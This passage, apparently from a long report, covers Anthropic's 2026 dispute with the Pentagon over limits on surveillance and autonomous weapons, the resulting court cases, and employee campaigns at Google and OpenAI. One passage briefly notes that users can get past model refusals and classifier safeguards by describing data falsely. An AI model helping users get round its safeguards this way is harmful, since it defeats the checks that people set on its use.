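Amodei also explained why "lawful" wasn't enough to rule out mass surveillance. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of these records, but a powerful model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't cover this practice if, as Amodei argued, much of it is legal.

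Amodei similarly told staff in a memo that the rule keeping a human involved in firing a weapon is Pentagon policy from the Biden administration, and that Hegseth could change it alone.

Amodei also told staff that near the end the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase described the use Anthropic feared most, and he found the request suspicious. It makes Parnell's denial harder to believe. But intelligence agencies analyze bulk data about foreigners every day, and their lawyers might have wanted the phrase out for that reason. Amodei's account also gives only one side of the negotiation.

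Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. Michael responded that night by accusing him of lying and having a "God complex".

### The designation

In a post at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

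Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the letter applied only to using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Michael was still negotiating that morning. He emailed Amodei a draft with the words "I think we are very close here", even though Hegseth had signed the formal determination the day before, based on Michael's memorandum. The simplest explanation is that the designation was partly a bargaining tool, though Michael may also have wanted to repair a situation that had gone further than he intended.

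### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran the weekend after Trump's order. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources confirming that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it. A Washington Post story carried by The News, citing three people familiar with the system, said Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped the military choose and rank targets as it struck 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. It is less clear which of the system's tasks Claude performed.

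None of this necessarily crossed Anthropic's red lines. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the military's statement that humans made the final decisions, and Anthropic's limit applied only to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Discussing the Maduro operation, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told Scientific American that a system that produces huge lists of targets for a person to approve has essentially automated the targeting, even though the person is still formally in charge.

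Gizmodo's *The Pentagon’s Claude Use in Iran Is a Reminder* pointed out that Anthropic had objected to hypothetical future uses, not to anything the military was doing. Amodei's March 5 statement supports this. He wrote that his top priority was to keep soldiers from losing their tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and he promised to provide the models at nominal cost, with continuing support from Anthropic's engineers.

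So some of those engineers were to keep supporting a military that had just blacklisted their company and was reportedly using their model to help choose targets in a war. That connected them more directly to killing than most Google employees were in 2018, when Maven labeled drone footage for analysts.

### How Anthropic's staff responded

No petition, open letter or resignation by Anthropic employees over Venezuela or Iran has become widely known. Secrecy explains part of this, since Anthropic can't even see the risk scores that the Pentagon's version of Claude records for its prompts. But by early March employees could read about Iran in the newspapers, and people at other companies have protested with less information.

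Employees' public comments were supportive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they cheered the company's refusal in online posts, while hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing it. Employees who disagreed had strong reasons to stay quiet. Arguing that Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms would have meant siding with officials who were calling the chief executive a liar, and arguing that it should never have worked with the Pentagon would have undermined the company during its best week with the public. The posts show that many employees were proud of the decision, but they don't indicate how many weren't.

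There is very little evidence of staff dissent in either direction. Axios reported in mid-February that some engineers were uneasy about Pentagon work, but the report relied on one unnamed source and predates the refusal. Some of those engineers probably felt better about the company afterward, while others might have noticed that Anthropic was still offering to support nearly everything the military did. A few of Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees must have wanted it to accept "all lawful uses", but none has argued for that publicly.

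The attacks probably did a lot to unite the staff. Anthropic's management was refusing an order from the Pentagon at some risk to the company, and the president had called its staff "leftwing nut jobs". Even an employee who had opposed the Palantir contract since 2024 would have thought it a bad time to complain about it.

Staff may also have influenced the outcome without protesting. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many employees had joined because of that purpose. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, drawing on Reuters, reported that investors were pushing for a settlement but that Amodei could no longer give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". If so, employees had leverage because he could predict their reaction. It is impossible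 to say how much this mattered, since Amodei had argued for the same limits in an essay in January and might have refused anyway.

The dispute's effect on hiring is mostly guesswork, because no public figures for applications or departures separate it from the effect of Anthropic's other attractions, including the money. Annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks around the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested that the red lines could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before its stock market listing. That seems likely, given that Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store.

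### The leaked memo

Within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts on February 27, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The Information published it on March 4. Amodei spent much of the memo attacking OpenAI, which had announced its own deal for classified systems on February 27. He wrote that the technical safeguards in such deals were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

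His reasoning also applies to Anthropic. A model can't detect whether a human will review its answer or whether the data it is analyzing describes Americans or foreigners, and users can often get around a refusal by describing the data falsely. But Anthropic's alternative was a contract clause, which Lin found the company had no technical means of enforcing. The clause would have given Anthropic a legal claim if it learned of a breach, and it might have made the Pentagon's lawyers more careful.

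Palantir had offered both labs a system that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei also thought that Palantir, which had worked with Anthropic for over a year, had assumed Anthropic's real problem was "some unhappy employees" whom it needed to placate. He apparently believed that Palantir saw the red lines as a staffing problem, and he plainly regarded that as an insult. His account is secondhand evidence of Palantir's attitude, and he was angry when he gave it.

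In the memo, Amodei explained the government's hostility more bluntly, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. He worried most that OpenAI's account of events would persuade its own employees. He called them "sort of a gullible bunch" because of the kind of people who choose to work there, though some of them were signing letters in his support.

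He apologized the day after the leak. He wrote that the memo came from a difficult day and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also said Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone to. The leaker's motive is unknown, and could as easily have been admiration for the memo as disagreement with it.

The leak probably hurt the negotiations, although Hegseth had already signed the designation. In the emails before the court, the talks end on the day of the leak. Michael later cited the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic, in a March 17 court declaration for the government. Lin gave this little weight because the determination didn't mention the memo and nothing suggested that officials had known of it when they acted.

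Staff may hear less from Amodei in the longer term, because he will presumably write fewer messages if he expects to read them in the press and then in a government filing. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) described how he had always shared his thoughts openly with employees on Slack, the company's chat system, and trusted them to keep what he wrote private. Hubinger had cited that kind of openness in defending the Palantir deal.

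### Two cases, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on March 9. The first, before Lin in San Francisco, challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the procurement law that Hegseth's letter cited. The second, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in the second case.

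Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking the measures before her while the case continued, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

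Lin's final ruling, on August 27, almost entirely favored Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it the constitutionally required chance to respond, and misused the procurement law. She based much of her ruling on how the technology works. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, the model doesn't change, and the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Any update is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

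The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements in the press. Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it didn't believe this. It had threatened to declare Claude essential, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the National Security Agency had reportedly started using in April.

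Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic after its refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she read the law as covering suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

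Katsas's worry is reasonable for refusals that a lab trains into a model, as the disease agency's experience showed. It is a weaker argument against Anthropic's two limits, because a contract clause can't shut anything down. The worry also applies to every lab whose models can refuse a request. The majority deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about a new technology in wartime, as judges often do, but Lin's account of the facts seems more convincing.

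Both rulings can be in effect at once because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but its contractors may use Claude for unrelated business, and civilian agencies may buy it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No ruling on the petition had been widely reported by early December.

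A court victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's Pentagon work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own lawyer had argued in court in May that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude if it was unhappy with it.

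## Employees of rival labs back Anthropic

More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic by February 27, 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Both companies were negotiating with the Pentagon at the time and stood to take over the work that Anthropic was about to lose.

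### What the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted

Only employees of Google and OpenAI could sign the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The organizers confirmed that signers currently worked at one of the two companies and let them stay anonymous in public, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Anonymity made signing safer, but it meant that outsiders had to trust the organizers' checks and executives couldn't tell whether the unnamed signers would be hard to replace.

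Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep Anthropic's two red lines by refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engineers who were proud to supply the Army could sign alongside those who wanted to cancel every defense contract but would settle for two limits. The first group would not have signed a letter against all military work, and the organizers had only days to gather names.

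If press reports were right, Google had less left to refuse than the letter's request to "continue to refuse" implied. On February 26, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed colleagues to reports that the company had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified Pentagon work. The message, which Turner later published in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), also cited a report that Google was close to a similar deal for classified work.

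### Why it mattered what the other company would do

Reece (2026) quotes the signers as writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The signers thought this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood, so they wanted the letter to create a shared understanding.

This is a coordination problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose Google would rather keep its limits if OpenAI does too, because the Pentagon would then have to accept the limits or do without both companies' models. Call Google's gain from refusing together G. If Google refuses but OpenAI gives in, the Pentagon gets an unrestricted model anyway, and Google loses the business and may be punished. Call Google's loss L. Google should then refuse only if it thinks the probability of OpenAI refusing is greater than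 L / (G + L). If L is three times G, Google has to be more than 75% sure that OpenAI will refuse.

OpenAI faces the same calculation, so both companies might give in even though both would have preferred to refuse. The Pentagon could encourage this by increasing L, as its threats against Anthropic probably did, or by letting each company suspect that the other was about to sign. The letter could reduce that suspicion but do little about the threats.

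The letter also provided only indirect reassurance, since executives would make the decision and the letter showed what some of their employees wanted. The signers wrote that they "hope" their leaders will stand together, which is much easier to ignore than a promise to resign.

The bigger difficulty is that G might be negative. A company that would happily take the business its rivals turn down doesn't need reassurance, and learning that they will refuse makes the contract more attractive. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, on terms Anthropic seemed to have rejected. OpenAI said the deal protected the same red lines, so by its own account it hadn't abandoned Anthropic's position. But the deal came the same day the letter was circulating, and it gave Google good reason to doubt that refusing would achieve anything.

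Elon Musk's xAI agreed to military use of its models before Google did, according to Fortune (2026), and the letter's organizers hadn't invited xAI's employees to sign. A joint refusal by Google and OpenAI would therefore have left the Pentagon with at least one supplier, but it would still have mattered because the Pentagon wanted several.

### How many people signed

Published signature totals differ mainly because people kept signing the letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gives the highest total, which might be a number like Fortune's rounded up.

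| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About February 27 | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 | The Decoder |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| March 10 | – | – | nearly 900 | Fortune |
| After the designation | – | – | almost 1,000 | TechRadar |

The February 28 breakdown comes from a marketing blog, which isn't an ideal source, but it fits between the other totals. If it is right, the number of signers roughly tripled in about a day. In that time Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and Hegseth announced the designation. Both moves presumably angered some people who hadn't cared much about the contract terms. Many employees would also have learned of the letter from the news coverage.

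Most of the signers worked at Google, but the participation rate was probably higher at OpenAI, which is far smaller. Google had 573 signers, about a seventh as many as the nearly 4,000 who signed the Maven petition in 2018, when the company was much smaller. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2026 letter, because the Maven signatures were counted after months of organizing and the later ones after a couple of days. The Maven petition was also about the signers' own employer, while the 2026 letter was partly about the treatment of another company. Even so, the total across both companies was still under 1,000 in March, which suggests that the letter never became a mass movement of Google staff.

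### The letter to Jeff Dean

A separate group of Google employees wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 employees who worked on AI had signed the letter. They wanted Google to rule out using Gemini to surveil American citizens or to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Firstpost, they asked Dean to do everything he could to stop any deal that allowed either use.

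Turner organized this letter and says about 250 people eventually signed it, all from Google DeepMind and Google's research division. He began by posting the February 26 message to colleagues in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, where it drew more than 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google disliked people organizing in its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately. He told signers not to share the letter outside the company.

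Turner chose Dean because he thought that Google would barely notice 100 ordinary research engineers quitting, but that losing someone as important as Dean would be a disaster. Dean had also voiced support for Anthropic's position, and in 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The letter was meant to show Dean that colleagues would back him if he confronted Google's chief executive.

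Turner was probably right that Dean had leverage. When Dean decided to leave Google for a startup in August 2026, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him, according to a report quoted in a later edit to Turner's essay. But no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon, and Dean had stayed when Google signed its classified contract in April. Turner doesn't believe Dean ever threatened to quit over the contract, and if he is right, the plan was never really tested.

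Turner also sought help from people outside the labs. On February 25 he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, chairs the association's steering committee. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members about a statement. But he also said it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand as Anthropic. Turner writes that the poll never happened and that one reason he heard was that Anthropic had already refused. He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and the association may have had better reasons than he reports.

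### Letters from the wider industry

After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, technology workers wrote to Congress and the Pentagon, urging the latter to withdraw the designation. MeriTalk reported that the signers included people from OpenAI, Slack, IBM, the coding company Cursor and the venture capital firm Salesforce Ventures. People could support this request even if they thought Anthropic's red lines were a mistake, which may be why investors and people at ordinary software companies signed. Many such firms have or want government customers, and their staff could imagine their employer being punished over a contract dispute.

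In a separate letter to Congress, more than 30 former defense officials and technology policy leaders, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, asked for an investigation of the Pentagon's threat. According to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), they called the threat a "dangerous precedent" because Congress had created the underlying power to keep out foreign adversaries.

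Worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft asked for much more. On February 27, people from the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid published a joint letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The last two groups campaign against their companies' work for Israel. The coalition wanted the companies to resist the Pentagon's terms and to disclose their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agencies.

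Amazon and Microsoft matter because labs often reach the military through these companies' clouds. Even if two labs kept their limits, a cloud provider could still do plenty of surveillance work. But these employee groups had been criticizing their employers long before the Anthropic dispute, so their letter is weaker evidence of changing opinion than a first protest by an AI researcher would be.

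### The amicus brief

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief in its support. The group consisted of 37 engineers, scientists and researchers, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* that Dean was one of them. Turner had signed, recruited some colleagues and then asked Dean to sign. Their lawyers came from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of government power.

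Judge Lin accepted the brief three days later, along with four others, in her *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026). The employees also filed in Anthropic's other case on March 13, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The signers argued on technical grounds that Anthropic's concerns were reasonable. They wrote that the best available AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that nobody should make such systems available for mass surveillance of Americans. They accepted that the necessary guardrails could be set up in various ways, so a signer didn't have to believe that a company's contract was the ideal place for them. Their support was useful to Anthropic because the Pentagon was treating the company's limits as a sign of hostility, and researchers at competing labs were saying they had the same concerns.

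Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Courts considering such a claim ask whether the punishment would discourage people from speaking, and the employees said this punishment would "chill professional debate" about the risks and benefits of advanced AI. They also warned that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness, a sensible argument to use against an administration that wanted to win a race with China.

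Alex Irpan, one of the signers, argues in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026) that Americans have some privacy because it takes a lot of work to combine everything the government holds on a person. AI could do most of that work, so officials could investigate almost anyone they liked. Irpan would accept a less efficient government to keep that obstacle. Amodei had made a similar argument about commercially available data.

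Irpan doesn't want fully autonomous weapons to exist, but argues that even someone who does should admit that AI isn't reliable enough for them. The only exception Irpan could think of was shooting down a missile already in flight, when a human would be too slow. Because the brief refers to currently available systems, its wording could satisfy both signers who oppose these weapons outright and those who object only because AI is still unreliable. That wording would also support the limit less as the technology improved.

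Irpan was fairly sympathetic to the Pentagon on the contract itself, because the government may choose which contracts it accepts and might reasonably object to restrictions that could affect its control of operations. But Irpan thought the Pentagon should only have canceled Anthropic's contract, and that trying to make the rest of the industry cut ties with the company was retribution that helped nobody, including the military.

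All 37 people signed in a personal capacity, and neither Google nor OpenAI filed a brief, although Microsoft did. Turner sent several memos asking Google's lawyers to file one, arguing that if the government could do this to Anthropic, it could threaten Google with the same treatment in every later negotiation. Google had another reason to care about the result, because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's disclosure statement, listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, names both Google and Amazon's cloud company as affiliates. Google's stake makes its employees' support for Anthropic somewhat less surprising than OpenAI employees' support.

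Signing in a personal capacity doesn't remove the risk. Irpan considered whether signing would affect future jobs, didn't expect a large effect, and decided there was no point in building a career "if you never spend it on things you believe in". Someone as senior as Dean had less to fear from Google but was more likely to attract the administration's attention.

### Effects in court and at the Pentagon

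Lin cited the employees' brief when she granted the preliminary injunction on March 26. She quoted the 37 signers' warning about professional debate to support her conclusion that the government's actions would discourage speech, as sbaumohl noted in a LessWrong post. The brief's contribution was modest, because several other briefs supported the same conclusion and her ruling depended much more on what officials had said and done. Dean's name on the brief probably made little difference to the judge.

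The brief seems to have had more effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on March 18, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the staff protests. A former official said the brief had added to these concerns by reminding people in the Pentagon that Google might back out again. Turner thinks this may have made the department more hesitant about a deal.

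If so, employees who wanted Google to refuse the Pentagon instead made some officials less keen on Google. This could have delayed the contract or led officials to insist on terms that would prevent Google from interfering later. The second outcome would have left the objectors worse off. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and other disagreements between Google and the Pentagon may have slowed the talks.

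The campaign didn't stop the contracts. OpenAI made its deal on the day the solidarity letter became news, and Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. By then Google's leaders had heard from staff through the solidarity letter, the letter to Dean, and direct messages from people like Turner. Senior managers had told Turner not to worry because Google wouldn't sign such a deal. That assurance may have persuaded some employees that they didn't need to push harder.

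OpenAI's claim that it had kept the red lines is some evidence that employees had indirect influence. Its executives evidently didn't want to be seen abandoning those lines, and they had to consider the staff who had just signed a public letter. But customers and the press were watching too, so it is hard to say how much difference the employees made.

### The uses the red lines left out

The letters with the most signatures from lab employees repeated Anthropic's limits, including their gaps. A company could have accepted both limits and still let intelligence agencies analyze foreigners' communications in bulk, or let the military use its model to suggest targets as long as a person approved each strike. The military's reported use of Claude in Iran apparently fell within the limits the signers defended.

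Human rights groups objected to this narrowness in a brief supporting neither side, Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026). Their coalition, which included the Center for Constitutional Rights, had first filed in March. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves" what counts as safe or lawful AI-assisted targeting, according to the Abolitionist Law Center (2026). De Dora was criticizing Anthropic and the government, but his criticism also applies to the employees, who asked their companies to adopt one supplier's definition of what was unacceptable.

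The employees could reasonably reply that they were responding to an ultimatum about two specific limits, and that it made little sense to demand ten others while the Pentagon was trying to remove those two. Signing also didn't mean approving of everything else. Turner, for example, called for solidarity with Anthropic in the same message in which he complained that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela. In March he drafted wider limits for Google, which would have required human control over each use of force and given people of every nationality some protection against AI profiling.

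In February, before the Anthropic dispute became urgent, Turner had emailed Pichai and two other Google executives, asking the company to stop working with the Department of Homeland Security because of abuses by immigration agents. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and none of the three replied. Asking for Anthropic's two red lines at least won the support of Google's chief scientist, but Turner found no binding version of either one in the contract the company signed.

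## OpenAI's classified agreement and the staff backlash of early 2026

Ninety-six OpenAI employees had signed the solidarity letter by the time the company announced its own Pentagon deal on the night of February 27, 2026, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*. Over the next four days, several employees publicly criticized the deal. Altman called the deal sloppy and changed part of it, then told staff they had no say in particular military operations.

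### From the memo to the deal

The military already had ChatGPT on its unclassified systems. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, talks about classified systems sped up during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and negotiations over this deal began on February 25.

Altman told staff in a memo on Thursday evening that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. He said OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He wrote that OpenAI would see whether it could get a classified deal that fit these principles. He planned to meet the company's safety teams on Friday before deciding, and promised an all-hands meeting and office hours as soon as possible.

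Altman therefore didn't hide the talks from his staff, but the public heard more about solidarity with Anthropic than about a deal. On Friday morning he told CNBC that the Pentagon shouldn't be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, and mentioned red lines that "we share with Anthropic", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Someone who saw only that interview would probably have expected OpenAI to hold out alongside Anthropic.

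The all-hands took place that afternoon, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Goldman (2026) reported on the meeting in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, using an attendee's account and a summary of the meeting. Altman described the agreement as a possibility. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", layers of technical, policy and human controls between the model and its users, and would not force the model to do a task it refused. OpenAI would choose which models to supply and run them only in the cloud, not on "edge" systems such as drones. He said the government was also willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

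Staff heard at the meeting that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the company's leaders. The leaders worried that AI surveillance could threaten democracy, but seemed to accept that national security officers need to spy abroad. Two OpenAI officials, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, spoke on national security. One of them blamed Anthropic's failure partly on Amodei, whose blog posts had upset the Pentagon.

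Altman announced the finished deal at 9:56 p.m. Eastern time, according to thezvi's timeline in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. Trump's order had come at 3:47 p.m., so staff had at most about six hours between hearing the outline of a deal and learning that it was done.

### The published terms and the March 2 changes

On Saturday OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI claimed three red lines of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

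OpenAI argued that it could enforce these limits better than Anthropic because it would run its own safety stack and keep staff with security clearances "in the loop". The stack would include classifiers, programs that check each prompt and block those that seem to cross a red line (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

Altman took questions on X that evening. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but said OpenAI had hurried to calm a conflict that threatened the whole industry. If it worked, he said, the company would "look like geniuses", and if not, people would keep seeing it as "rushed and uncareful".

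By that test, the deal failed, because the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the following week. The deal may even have made this easier, since having a replacement ready gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise with Anthropic. A New York Times report quoted by thezvi says that Emil Michael already had a framework agreed with OpenAI when Anthropic's deadline passed. Altman may still have been sincere about his motive, as he publicly opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

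On Sunday, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the contract did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information. On Monday night, March 2, Altman announced new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

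Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman himself had approached Michael to rework the contract, and that the two sides hadn't yet formally signed the new wording. In a message to employees that he later shared on X, Altman wrote that the company had been trying to prevent a much worse outcome but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### Objections to the terms

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, criticized the company for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding what Gao called "window dressing" to suggest further limits. If the extra clauses mostly restate the law, they would have been just as weak after six months of negotiation, so this objection doesn't depend on how quickly OpenAI made the deal.

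In posts that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI employee who goes by roon argued that no contract or guardrail can protect a company from a customer with its own secret courts and full secrecy about its data, so "every deal you make here is a trust relationship". When someone took this to mean that Anthropic had been foolish to resist, roon replied that resisting looked like "quite a defensible move". If roon is right, staff mainly had to decide whether they trusted the Pentagon, which was then punishing a supplier over contract terms.

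The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X on Monday that "i personally don't think this deal was worth it". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the post drew nearly 500,000 views. McLaughlin was judging the deal as a whole, and his reasons may have been its terms, the damage to OpenAI's reputation or the harm to Anthropic. He posted before Altman announced the changes, so the post doesn't show what he thought of the revised contract. He later called the internal discussion "overwhelming" but said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds.

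The best-known staff criticism was limited to the red lines, so it mostly left out the surveillance of foreigners that had worried OpenAI's leaders. Altman wrote on X that he had accepted that the US military would do some of this, "but I still don't like it", and that he didn't think the decision was his.

### Objections to haste and secrecy

Other employees could have accepted a Pentagon contract but disliked how the company had made this one. One told CNN anonymously that many colleagues saw a need to support the government in its competition with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important agreement. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Gold quotes the employee attributing the anger partly to "how it was perceived, how it was communicated". The employee also said that many "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon.

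Altman conceded almost at once that the deal had been rushed, first on Saturday night, then in Monday's message and at Tuesday's meeting. This was the easiest complaint to concede because he could apologize for haste without giving up the deal.

OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract, so most employees had to judge it from a few paragraphs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that nobody could tell how strong the limits were without reading the rest. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted independent legal counsel to analyze Monday's wording. She then reposted outside analyses, some supporting the company and others calling the text "weasel language". According to Nolan, OpenAI staff and outside analysts also proposed that independent lawyers read the full contract and report to concerned employees.

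The request for a legal review seems modest, since lawyers with security clearances could have read the contract without making it public. Staff also had good reason not to rely on the company's account. Mulligan, one of the people trying to reassure them, had told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept (2026) called this false and cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report. OpenAI isn't known to have arranged the review.

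The haste also affected the contract's substance. Bulk commercial data was one of the main issues over which the talks with Anthropic broke down, yet OpenAI signed a contract that didn't mention it. OpenAI would probably have caught the omission if it had spent a few more days with outside lawyers.

The contract documents released in September 2026 gave staff another reason to have wanted to read the full agreement. The Intercept reported that the February 27 version provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. OpenAI had told the public that its engineers would help the government, but presented them mainly as a safeguard. It is awkward for an engineer to police a command while also being responsible for making the system useful to it. The contract's "System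 Oversight" section might explain how this works, but the government blacked out all of it.

### Employees who defended the deal

Boaz Barak, who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that the contract was not the same one Anthropic had rejected. In a post quoted in a summary of Business Insider's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*, he called it "quite likely" that OpenAI had stronger guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons than Anthropic ever had, though he acknowledged that he didn't know all the details of Anthropic's contract. He also thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a supplier always depends somewhat on how the Pentagon reads the terms.

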